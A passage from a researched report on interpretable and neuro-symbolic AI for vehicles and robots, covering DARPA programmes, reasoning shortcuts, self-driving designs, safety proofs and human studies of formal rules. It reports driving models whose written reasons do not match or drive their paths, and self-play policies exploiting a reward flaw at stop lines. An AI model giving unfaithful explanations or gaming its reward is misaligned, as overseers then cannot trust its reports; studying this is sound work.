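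The experiment provides less evidence about how hybrids compare with black boxes, because the rival system was also modular, with a neural network for vision and a conventional planner. The drone also started with a perfect map of walls, trees and roads, so its planner did not depend on a network to detect them. About three in ten of the sightings it reported during flight were wrong, so even with a readable model, a user would have had to check each report against the images.

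Vanderbilt University leads one of the ANSR projects. Its project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, acknowledges that the claims for neuro-symbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". DARPA planned to address that problem with the live exercise. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) describes the exercise as the culmination of the programme, with a fully autonomous system operating on military sites. ANSR's budget fell from $19 million in 2025 to $4 million in 2026, which Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) interprets as a sign that the programme is probably close to completion.

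### CLARA's proofs and targets

DARPA's newer programme, CLARA, puts more weight on explanation. Its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks. Engineers usually understand safety assurance more broadly, to include hazards, testing and the conditions of use. Because CLARA's definition requires explainability, a controller that nobody could understand would not meet it, however much evidence there was that it was safe.

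In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), criticises the common practice of adding pieces of logical reasoning to a learned model from outside. On one slide, he calls for guardrails "built into models, not tacked on outside", with the example of a weapon system that must not choose a target too close to a school bus. DARPA's typical example of tacking on is a learned model that sends requests to a separate reasoning program. In CLARA, logic would be part of the model's training and of every conclusion it reaches. Grosof cites DeepProbLog to show that such a combination is possible.

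The criticism is fair where the learned model controls when the reasoning program runs and how its answer is used, because the model can then bypass the rule. It is much weaker against a safety monitor that checks every command and can overrule the network. Moving the school-bus rule inside the model would not help if the detector missed a bus, because the rule would still depend on that detector. A model with built-in rules could have other advantages, such as needing fewer training examples or conflicting less often with the monitor.

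CLARA's targets are ambitious:

| What DARPA will measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with an error rate no worse than the state of the art |
| Explanations | Logical and arranged in levels, unfolding into at most ten steps |
| Reliability on a combined task | Better than the state of the art |
| Kinds of AI in one system | At least two in the first phase and three in the second |
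| Computing time | Must not grow exponentially with the amount of knowledge |
| Training data | Less than the state of the art needs, in the second phase |

All of these are goals. An amendment to the call for proposals set the expected start at 22 June 2026 (DARPA, 2026), so the 15-month first phase would last until September 2027. Grosof reports one earlier result, from a 2015 trial in which a rule-based program checked compliance with a US banking regulation. The program was about a thousand times faster than the mostly manual methods of the time and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms, but it did not have to interpret camera images.

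The target for computing time is hard to meet because the number of combinations doubles with every uncertain fact. Two objects give four combinations, as in the bus example, but 600 uncertain facts give 2⁶⁰⁰, a number with 181 digits. Grosof proposes looking for structure among the facts. If the 600 facts fall into 60 groups of ten, and the groups are truly independent, the program needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers. DARPA expects the teams to find ways to learn this structure from data.

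DARPA wants explanations in levels, so that a reader can open one step to see the reasoning beneath it. If the ten-step limit applies separately to the reasoning beneath each step, an explanation three levels deep could contain up to 1,000 steps at the lowest level. Researchers would need to test whether readers can follow even ten steps.

### When the symbols do not match the world

ANSR and CLARA both rely on the premise that we can learn something about the world from a proof about symbols. A valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the facts and rules. For the delivery vehicle to be safe, the symbol "bus" must also correspond to actual buses, the rule must be a good one, and the brakes must work. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call this the "symbolic–physical gap" in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Information can be lost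 when software turns sensor readings into symbols, and again when it turns a decision into motion.

A system could meet CLARA's main target, verifiability, without being more accurate than existing detectors. If the best existing detector misses 2 school buses in 100, a new system could miss the same 2 and still fully meet the target by producing a flawless proof for every decision.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. A detector is well calibrated if, among all the objects to which it gives a 0.04 chance of being a bus, about 4 in 100 are buses. One prospective bidder told DARPA that probabilistic reasoning offers guarantees only when the network is well calibrated. The bidder also asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus may be inside a target area. DARPA replied that the programme would provide information about the probabilities, such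 as upper and lower bounds, but did not name a figure.

Bounds on the detector's probabilities would help in some cases. If the detector reported a 1 to 4 percent chance that object A was a bus and a 1 to 10 percent chance that object B was, the chance of a bus nearby would lie between 2 and 13.6 percent. A cautious rule would use the upper figure and stop the vehicle. But a detector that is confidently wrong can report narrow bounds around 0.1 percent, and the vehicle would still drive on. Calibration on test roads may also fail to carry over to a snowy street, a problem known as distribution shift.

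Even perfect calibration would not make the rule safe. If the vehicle meets 1,000 scenes in which the chance of a bus is exactly 4 percent, it will drive on in all of them, and a bus will be there in about 40, even though the proof is correct each time and the rule works as written. No proof inside the vehicle can settle whether 5 percent is an acceptable limit, because that is a judgement about risk.

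Training through the rules can also cause an error that is harder to notice, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The system reaches the right answers, but its symbols may not mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The rule treats the two symbols alike, so the network can learn to output "red light" for pedestrians as well. The car still stops whenever it should, so the error doesn't lower its measured accuracy, but it wrongly reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian.

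The mistake is harmless under the original rules but becomes dangerous when someone changes them. Suppose engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may drive through a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. When the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, it reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the vehicle drives on and could kill the pedestrian. Reusing parts and editing rules in this way are among the main attractions of neuro-symbolic AI. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for "pedestrian" would not help, because the symbol does not reliably correspond to actual pedestrians.

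Such shortcuts come from symmetries in the rules, as *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) explains. In the digit experiment, a network trained only on the example 1 + 2 = 3 could swap the two digits and still get the sum right. Adding the example 1 + 1 = 2 would expose the swap, because the network would answer 4. Engineers can look for such gaps in a small set of rules, but a vehicle has far more rules and training scenes.

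The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, for instance by marking every pedestrian and every red light in the training images. This requires much of the work that learning from final answers was supposed to avoid. Marconato and colleagues say that finding an effective remedy without heavy labelling is an open problem.

Zheng and colleagues recommend checking a system's symbolic picture of the world rather than treating it as "unquestionable ground truth". A detector would report the evidence for each symbol and the conditions in which it is reliable, and would output "unknown" when those conditions fail. A delivery vehicle with mud on its lens could then stop because its detector output "unknown" for whether a bus was near. This handles uncertainty the software can detect, but not a clear image that the network misreads with high confidence.

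### Finding where the error entered

Supporters can reply that readable symbols at least show where an error occurred. Suppose an investigator examines why the delivery vehicle drove past the school bus. In the log, object B has a 0.001 chance of being a bus, but the saved image shows a bus. The arithmetic and the rule are correct, so the fault is in the detector.

Modular systems have the same advantage, which depends on someone comparing the symbols with the world. That usually happens after something has gone wrong. A reasoning shortcut can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody has a reason to look while the car makes the right decisions. To catch one, engineers would have to check the explanations of correct decisions too, for example by looking for stops at "red lights" where the image shows no traffic light.

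As with AlphaTruck's terrain labeller, finding the faulty part does not explain why it failed and may not make it easy to repair. If the investigation had traced the fault to the 5 percent limit instead, an engineer could have changed that number and calculated the effect on every recorded scene. But engineers would have to retrain the detector, and DARPA noted when it launched ANSR that retraining is not guaranteed to remove a defect.

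## End-to-end and modular designs for self-driving cars

Many engineers prefer modular systems for self-driving cars, partly because they can trace a crash to a detector or a rule only if the software has separate parts. Others prefer end-to-end systems. The two groups disagree about data, safety and unusual scenes, though many recent designs combine elements of both approaches.

### Testing the parts or the whole

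Engineers can test a module by itself, for instance by checking a pedestrian detector against labelled images. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua based a mathematical argument on this in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Both worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

Rare failures take too much testing to measure, a problem Sikorsky also faced with its helicopter. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Testing that directly would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Engineers would have to start again whenever they changed a line of the planning software.

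A modular design offers a shortcut. Suppose a camera and a radar look for cars separately, and the vehicle overlooks a car only if both miss it. Then

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera missed)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that when the other sensor misses a car, the radar's miss rate is at most c times its ordinary rate, where c is close to 1. If each sensor misses one car in 1,000 and c is 1.1, both miss at most 1.1 cars in a million. Engineers need only thousands of examples to measure each sensor's rate, but millions to measure the combined rate directly. The number of examples saved grows exponentially with the number of nearly independent parts. An end-to-end network has no such parts, so testers must measure the failure rate of the whole network.

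The weak point is c, because the same car can fool both sensors. An overturned lorry may look unlike anything in the camera's training images, and the radar software may ignore it because it isn't moving. If the radar misses one in ten of the cars that the camera misses, c is 100 and both miss one car in 10,000. To confirm that c is close to 1, engineers would have to examine thousands of cars that the camera missed. Since the camera misses one car in 1,000, finding them would take millions of examples, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid. Engineers can stage scenes that fool the camera, but only the kinds they have thought of.

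The proof also excludes failures that happen while every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of an exploding tyre and assume such failures are very rare. A hazard that nobody built a module to detect would be another example.

Two later theoretical papers, neither about driving, together suggest that the data advantage of modules depends on the task. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyses models that reach an answer by repeating a learned step. The amount of data needed does not depend on the number of steps if the training examples show every step, but it can grow in proportion to that number if they show only the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), however, constructs an artificial task in which the single step is hard to learn but the whole task needs no examples.

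### What modules leave out

In a modular design, each module passes on only the information its designers chose to include. A perception module might report a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone, so the planner can't allow for it. An end-to-end network can learn to use any detail in the image that improves its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA's paper on its driving model, similarly argues that without hand-engineered interfaces, engineers can train the whole system together. It also acknowledges that end-to-end systems remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations, where there are few examples to learn from.

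Hand-written rules can also fail in such situations. A car programmed never to cross a solid line will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry, whereas a network may have learned from human drivers to go around it.

Supporters of end-to-end learning also expect it to improve with scale. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports results for a driving policy trained by self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Increasing the number of training maps from 10 to 50,000 raised the policy's score from 0.31 to 0.91 out of 1 and cut its rate of at-fault collisions from 43% to 4%. Most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 maps. A hand-written planner does not benefit from extra maps unless an engineer rewrites it.

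Learned driving policies can also miss rules that are easy to write down. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies intended for streets in Tartu, Estonia. They ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other drivers to cooperate.

End-to-end models now score very well on some tests. *PlanWAM* (2026) reports 90.9 points on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark made from recorded drives, where human driving scores 90.3. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) describes a model trained without human driving to imitate that outscored every other sensor-based system on two NAVSIM tests. But NAVSIM scores planned paths only a few seconds long, so its results are weak evidence of how a model handles the small errors that build up over a longer drive. Such errors made the imitation-trained car on the dirt track crash.

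### Designs that mix the two

The line between end-to-end and modular designs has blurred. For example, UniAD, a well-known research model, is end-to-end but contains modules that track other vehicles, map the road and forecast motion, and people can read their outputs. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) explains that UniAD's learned planner works from the modules' internal features. The planner may therefore drive into a stopped car that the readable outputs clearly show.

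Tesla and Wayve have promoted end-to-end driving, while Mobileye argued for modular designs that still allow for machine learning. In its 2016 paper, each module can be a trained network or hand-written code, whichever works better. Its 2017 design uses reinforcement learning to rate manoeuvres such as overtaking the car on the left.

NVIDIA presents Alpamayo-R1 as an advance on end-to-end driving but also calls its architecture modular. One network interprets the scene and writes a reason, and another produces the path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Waymo's EMMA as an end-to-end model that writes a four-part rationale before it outputs a path. Like AlphaTruck, the planners Raquel Urtasun worked on before founding Waabi generate many candidate paths, but they choose among them with learned costs.

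### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's answer to the problem of 30 billion test miles is to prove that the planner is safe. Its rule set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because other cars can surround it and hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim instead for a car that never causes one. They formalise five rules:

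1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate how much room the rear car needs if the front car suddenly brakes hard:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during that time and must then brake at no less than b. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

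Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. Let a be 2, b be 4 and B be 8 metres per second squared.

- During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres, almost exactly the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep.

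When the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within half a second and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves just enough room for this, so each dangerous episode ends without a collision and the next begins from a safe distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars following RSS do not collide along the direction of the lane.

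The guarantee depends on the values assumed. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, its 25-metre braking distance no longer counts, and the rear car needs a gap of 65.4 metres. If rain reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared while the front car can still brake at 8, the rear car needs 58.8 metres. Engineers could make the car always leave room for a sudden stop, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because these define what a driver may reasonably assume about others. The proof also assumes that the front car does not reverse.

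The proof also assumes correct measurements. To handle sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on separate systems that check each other. If each of two systems fails in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. The uncertain number c from the 2016 argument therefore still applies to the sensing, which the proof does not cover.

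Engineers can also use RSS as a runtime monitor around an end-to-end network if another part of the car measures the distance and speed of nearby vehicles.

### Rule-based and learned planners on nuPlan

A self-driving car can also use rules to decide how to drive. nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic, lets researchers compare planners in 15-second scenes. Each planner receives a detailed map and the exact position of every other road user. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) uses nuPlan to compare a simple rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with learned planners.

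PDM-Closed finds the centre line of its lane and generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It assumes all other road users will keep their current speed and direction, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. It then follows the best one, or brakes hard if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

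In scenes where other cars react, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100, and the best learned planner scored 72. Even a formula for following the car in front, published more than twenty years earlier, scored 77. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned add-on won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The add-on predicted the later part of the human driver's path. These predictions counted towards the score but had almost no effect on how the car drove.

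The learned planners were much better at predicting what the human driver had done. On that test, a small network scored 86 and PDM-Closed scored 42. But when the network had to drive, its errors accumulated and it could leave the road, so its driving score was 54.

These results are weaker evidence for rules than they seem. PDM-Closed scores its candidates with a formula very similar to the benchmark's own. It never changes lanes. In these tests it also had perfect information about its surroundings, which no real car has.

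The table shows where the comparison stands on the same set of scenes, with other cars reacting.

| Planner | How it chooses a path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GRID-Planner | Learned | 82.6 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 |
| Look's best rule-based planner | Rules | 90.4 |
| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement learning | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by self-play | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Rules and learning | 94.2 |

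The first figure comes from *GRID-Planner* (2026), and the others come from Look and from Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*. A learned planner has now outscored PDM-Closed, so the 2023 result no longer shows that rule-based planners drive better than learned ones. GIGAFLOW and CaRL, the two strongest learned planners in the table, both learned by trial and error, which lets a planner practise recovering from its own mistakes.

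Mosaic is a hybrid in which two planners, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* (an extended version of FlowDrive), each propose a path at every step. A shared monitor rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision. The software then uses a formula to choose between the remaining paths, or the car brakes hard if none remain. An engineer can see from the log which planner supplied the path the car followed at each step and why the software rejected the other one.

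Mosaic's gain in safety came from its monitor, not from adding a readable planner to a learned one. With their original built-in checks, PDM-Closed (the readable planner) and FlowDrive* (the learned one) each caused 25 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Under Mosaic's stricter monitor, which works at all speeds and brakes about twice as hard, PDM-Closed caused 17 alone, FlowDrive* caused 15 alone, and the two combined caused 16. Without any monitor, the combination caused 40.

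The combination helped the car make progress, especially in unusual scenes. On a harder benchmark called interPlan, Mosaic scored 54, compared with 44 for FlowDrive* and 43 for PDM-Closed under the same monitor. Where crashed cars blocked the road, each planner scored zero alone, but Mosaic scored 30 by switching between them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a simpler arrangement in which PDM-Closed drives until it finds no acceptable path, then hands control to a learned policy. PDM-Closed's weakness in unusual scenes comes partly from its particular design. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that a planner with more flexible replanning did significantly better.

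### The same comparison with imperfect perception

Look tested whether rule-based planning still works when the planner's information about the road comes from a neural network. He kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners. The cars drove through 436 scenes in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images.

Nine of the 16 beat UniAD's own planner. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, and UniAD's planner did so in 31. When other cars steered straight at it, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn.

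The experiment also shows how readable outputs can help engineers find the cause of a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception outputs, so UniAD's planner caused the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not tell whether perception or planning was the cause. To find out, he would have to give both planners the true positions of the other cars.

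The result does not show that learned planners are worse in general. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes, and all of Look's results with imperfect perception come from UniAD.

### Models that write out their reasons

Some companies hope to make end-to-end driving understandable by having the model generate explanations for its decisions. Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, which produces both text and motion from images. It uses images from several cameras and the car's recent movement to write a short "chain of causation", such as a decision to move right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. A second network uses the images and the text to plan about six seconds of driving. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

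To teach the model to write reasons, NVIDIA labelled recorded drives. Human annotators or GPT-5 identified what might have influenced the driver in the two seconds before a decision, checked what the driver did in the next six seconds, and wrote a sentence connecting the two. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for good reasons, safe paths and agreement between them. Because nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, the training sentences are post hoc explanations of human driving.

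According to *Alpamayo-R1*, planning was up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than with a version that produced only a path. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These results are good evidence that training with reasons improves driving, but they don't show that the sentence written at a given moment affects the path, because the training may have improved the network in ways that no longer depend on the text.

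### Whether the written reasons cause the driving

Researchers can test this by replacing the text and seeing whether the path changes. Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, first tested ORION, whose stated intentions matched its actions better than those of the other models they tested. They took a text that had led ORION to brake and gave it to the model throughout a drive on an empty road. The distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average, and by 0.43 metres when the words were in random order. When they replaced the text with the word "depicts", repeated many times, the distance fell by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affects ORION's driving, but not through what the words mean. ORION's stated reasons and actions probably agree because both respond to the same images.

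Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then put an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text that described the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, though it stopped every time when it wrote its own text. It always stopped for a car blocking the lane. The effects would probably be smaller on real roads, because the model had trained on real images and the simulator's images were unfamiliar.

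Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving. They compared texts with a changed meaning against paraphrases, so that wording alone could not explain the result. ORION and another model, AutoVLA, responded more to the removal of the text than to most changes in its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 again responded to the meaning, but even the strongest change moved its path only a fifth as much as blanking out the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, though, and the same change in meaning moved the end of the path about two metres more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a great deal beside a cyclist.

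They also checked whether each model's planned path matched the direction stated in its text. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, although changing the stated decision barely affected the path. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a car that edges right on a left-hand bend still ends up further left than where it started. But an investigator could not rely on such text even to learn which way the car had planned to go.

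Other tests had similar results. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes driving models that also receive the car's recent motion as text. When the researchers slightly altered the motion figures, a model planned a sideways swerve for a stationary car, even though its written reasoning was still correct. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at planning a path for the changed scene.

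If the text controlled the car more tightly, the stated reasons would better match the real causes of the car's actions, but errors in the text would also cause driving errors, as the pedestrian trials show. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting how far the text can affect safety-critical decisions. A runtime monitor could do this by rejecting any path that leads to a collision, regardless of the text.

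*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to improve the training sentences instead. A rule-based planner chooses the path, and software turns the planner's record of constraints, candidate paths and safety checks into the written reason. Each training sentence then describes what determined the path. A network that learns from these examples could still produce the right sentence and the right path without using the sentence to choose the path, so engineers would have to repeat the replacement tests on the finished model.

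## Whether people can understand an interpretable controller

A person may read a correct explanation of a machine's decision, or the rules, tree or formula that controls the machine, and still be unable to tell what it will do next. Researchers can measure interpretability by showing people a controller and asking what it would do, but they seldom have. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic, a family of formal languages for conditions over time, as something people can interpret. Three of the papers cited social science research to support the claim, and none tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

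### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching set of questions that ends in actions. A rover's tree might ask whether an obstacle is closer than 2 metres, then whether the left side is clear, and then turn left. Good trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, first train a neural network and then train a tree to copy it. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

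1. The network performs the task several times, and the software records each situation and the network's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree performs the task, and the software records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached.
4. The software adds the new records to the old ones, fits another tree and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

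Pan and colleagues trained their racing car in a similar way. VIPER adds a weight for each situation s:

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward from s if the network acts as usual, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action. In the video game Pong, almost any move will do while the ball is far away, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move loses the point, so VIPER trains the tree on more situations like this.

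The resulting trees perform well. In Pong, a tree with 769 nodes, each either a question or an action, matched the network's perfect score. Without the weights, a perfect score required 7,967 nodes. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, whereas the network worked from the screen image, so a robot with such a tree would still need something to interpret its camera images. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

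Size matters most when an engineer wants to predict what a tree will do across all situations. If every path through the tree has ten yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, and the engineer may have to consider all of them. The half-cheetah's tree has nearly 4,900. Explaining one past decision is easier, because the engineer only has to follow the ten answers that led to it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves, even though one can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action.

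Some of this size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of only three nodes (one question and two actions) to balance a pole on a moving cart. Anyone can understand that tree completely, but the task is very simple.

A decision tree also explains only its own decisions. If engineers use the tree to control the robot, its tests determine what the robot does. If they keep the neural network in control and use the tree to explain it, the explanation is post hoc and may be wrong wherever the tree and the network disagree.

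### Judging whether a set of rules is good enough

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that does defence work, tested whether people understand readable rules when the rules are short. Siu and colleagues, who work there, used signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on how measured quantities change over time. If d is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, then

G[0,10] (d ≥ 2)

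means that the robot stays at least 2 metres from the wall for the next 10 seconds. G stands for "globally". Replacing it with F, for "finally", would require the robot to be that far away only at some moment in those 10 seconds.

In the study, 62 adults judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants saw the starting positions and a set of STL rules, then decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could obey the rules. After instruction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases.

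Suppose the rules require a blue agent to bring the flag home within 30 steps and to avoid red agents for the first 20. Many paths that obey these rules win, but a path that runs into a red agent at step 25 obeys them too and loses. The rules therefore don't guarantee a win, and a participant has to look for losing paths to notice this.

Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone choosing among the three answers at random would be right about 33% of the time. But half of the rule sets were good, so someone who approved every one without reading it would be right about half the time.

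Participants approved rule sets more often than they rejected them, even when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a robot, approving bad rules is more dangerous than rejecting good ones, which only wastes time.

The researchers presented the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to how often they were right, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the rules made no significant difference either, but Siu told MIT News (2023) that no rule set was longer than a paragraph, far shorter than the rules for any real system.

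Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Greater familiarity went with higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. The familiar participants were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The group was small, but the result is a reason not to treat an expert's confidence as evidence that a rule set is safe.

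### Practice with examples

Working through examples might help people understand the rules better. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. An agent had to reach a goal in at most 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each participant judged ten rule sets, this time deciding only whether the agent would always win or might lose.

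One group only had to approve or reject a rule set. A second group also had to draw three winning paths before approving it, or one losing path before rejecting it. A third group did the same as the second, but got software feedback on whether each path obeyed the rules. The groups were right 62%, 66% and 67% of the time, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The overall figure of 65% is not an improvement on the first study's 45%, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. It also excludes eight people who gave up on the task. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time participants spent, and a quarter of all participants said the task was confusing or frustrating.

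When people wrongly approved a bad rule set, the paths they had drawn tended to obey the rules. They had understood the rules well enough to produce examples, but three winning paths cannot prove that no losing path exists. A person checking a robot's rules faces the same problem, with far more possible paths.

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues at Brown University studied a related language, linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events without clock times. They ran three written surveys and a round in which people thought aloud. Researchers in fields such as formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of students.

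Operators in linear temporal logic (LTL) can mislead people when they share names with everyday words. "Keep the gripper closed until the robot is home" suggests that the gripper should open when the robot arrives. The usual LTL "until" does not require that, but it does require the robot to get home eventually, which the English sentence leaves open. Greenman and colleagues found that errors were most common when people translated English into formulas. The same problem affects safety monitors, because someone has to write the conditions they enforce.

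People do better when they check one case at a time. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the Brown data, in which participants judged whether a formula fitted one particular sequence of events, and found a higher success rate than in their own study. Part of the difference may come from the participants' training and from having two possible answers instead of three. But the task was also easier, just as following one path through a decision tree is easier than predicting the whole tree.

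### Learning to predict a teammate from its behaviour

People who work with a robot can learn what to expect from it even if they never read its rules. Lincoln Laboratory studied this in 2021 with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can exchange only a few kinds of hint. Twenty-nine people played with two programs without knowing which was which. One program followed hand-written rules, and the other was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with partners it had not trained with.

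Team scores did not differ significantly between the rule-based and learned partners, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one. According to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned partner unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well. Experienced players disliked it most. Three people scored 24 out of 25 with the learned partner, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for the rule-based one.

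The players never saw the rules, so this result doesn't show that people prefer readable controllers. They preferred how the rule-based program behaved, and a learned program might behave that way too. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of programs with 241 people, and some learned partners received higher ratings than the rule-based ones. Researchers had trained these partners with off-belief learning. In its simplest version, this method produces a program that bases its moves on the state of the game, without relying on private conventions that a human partner would have to guess.

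The team's score correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.20, excluding a program that played at random) and accounted for about 4% of their variation. Obvious blunders seemed to matter. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a partner playing a card came after it had played one that was clearly unplayable from the information it had.

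An opaque teammate can therefore seem easier to understand than a rule-based one. But the ratings measured only how well people felt they understood their partner, and nobody had to predict its next move. The STL experts' confidence shows that people can feel they understand a system when they don't. If a soldier says a robot is predictable and nobody has checked the soldier's predictions, the report is better evidence that the soldier accepts the robot than that the robot is predictable.

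### Explanations drawn from opaque networks

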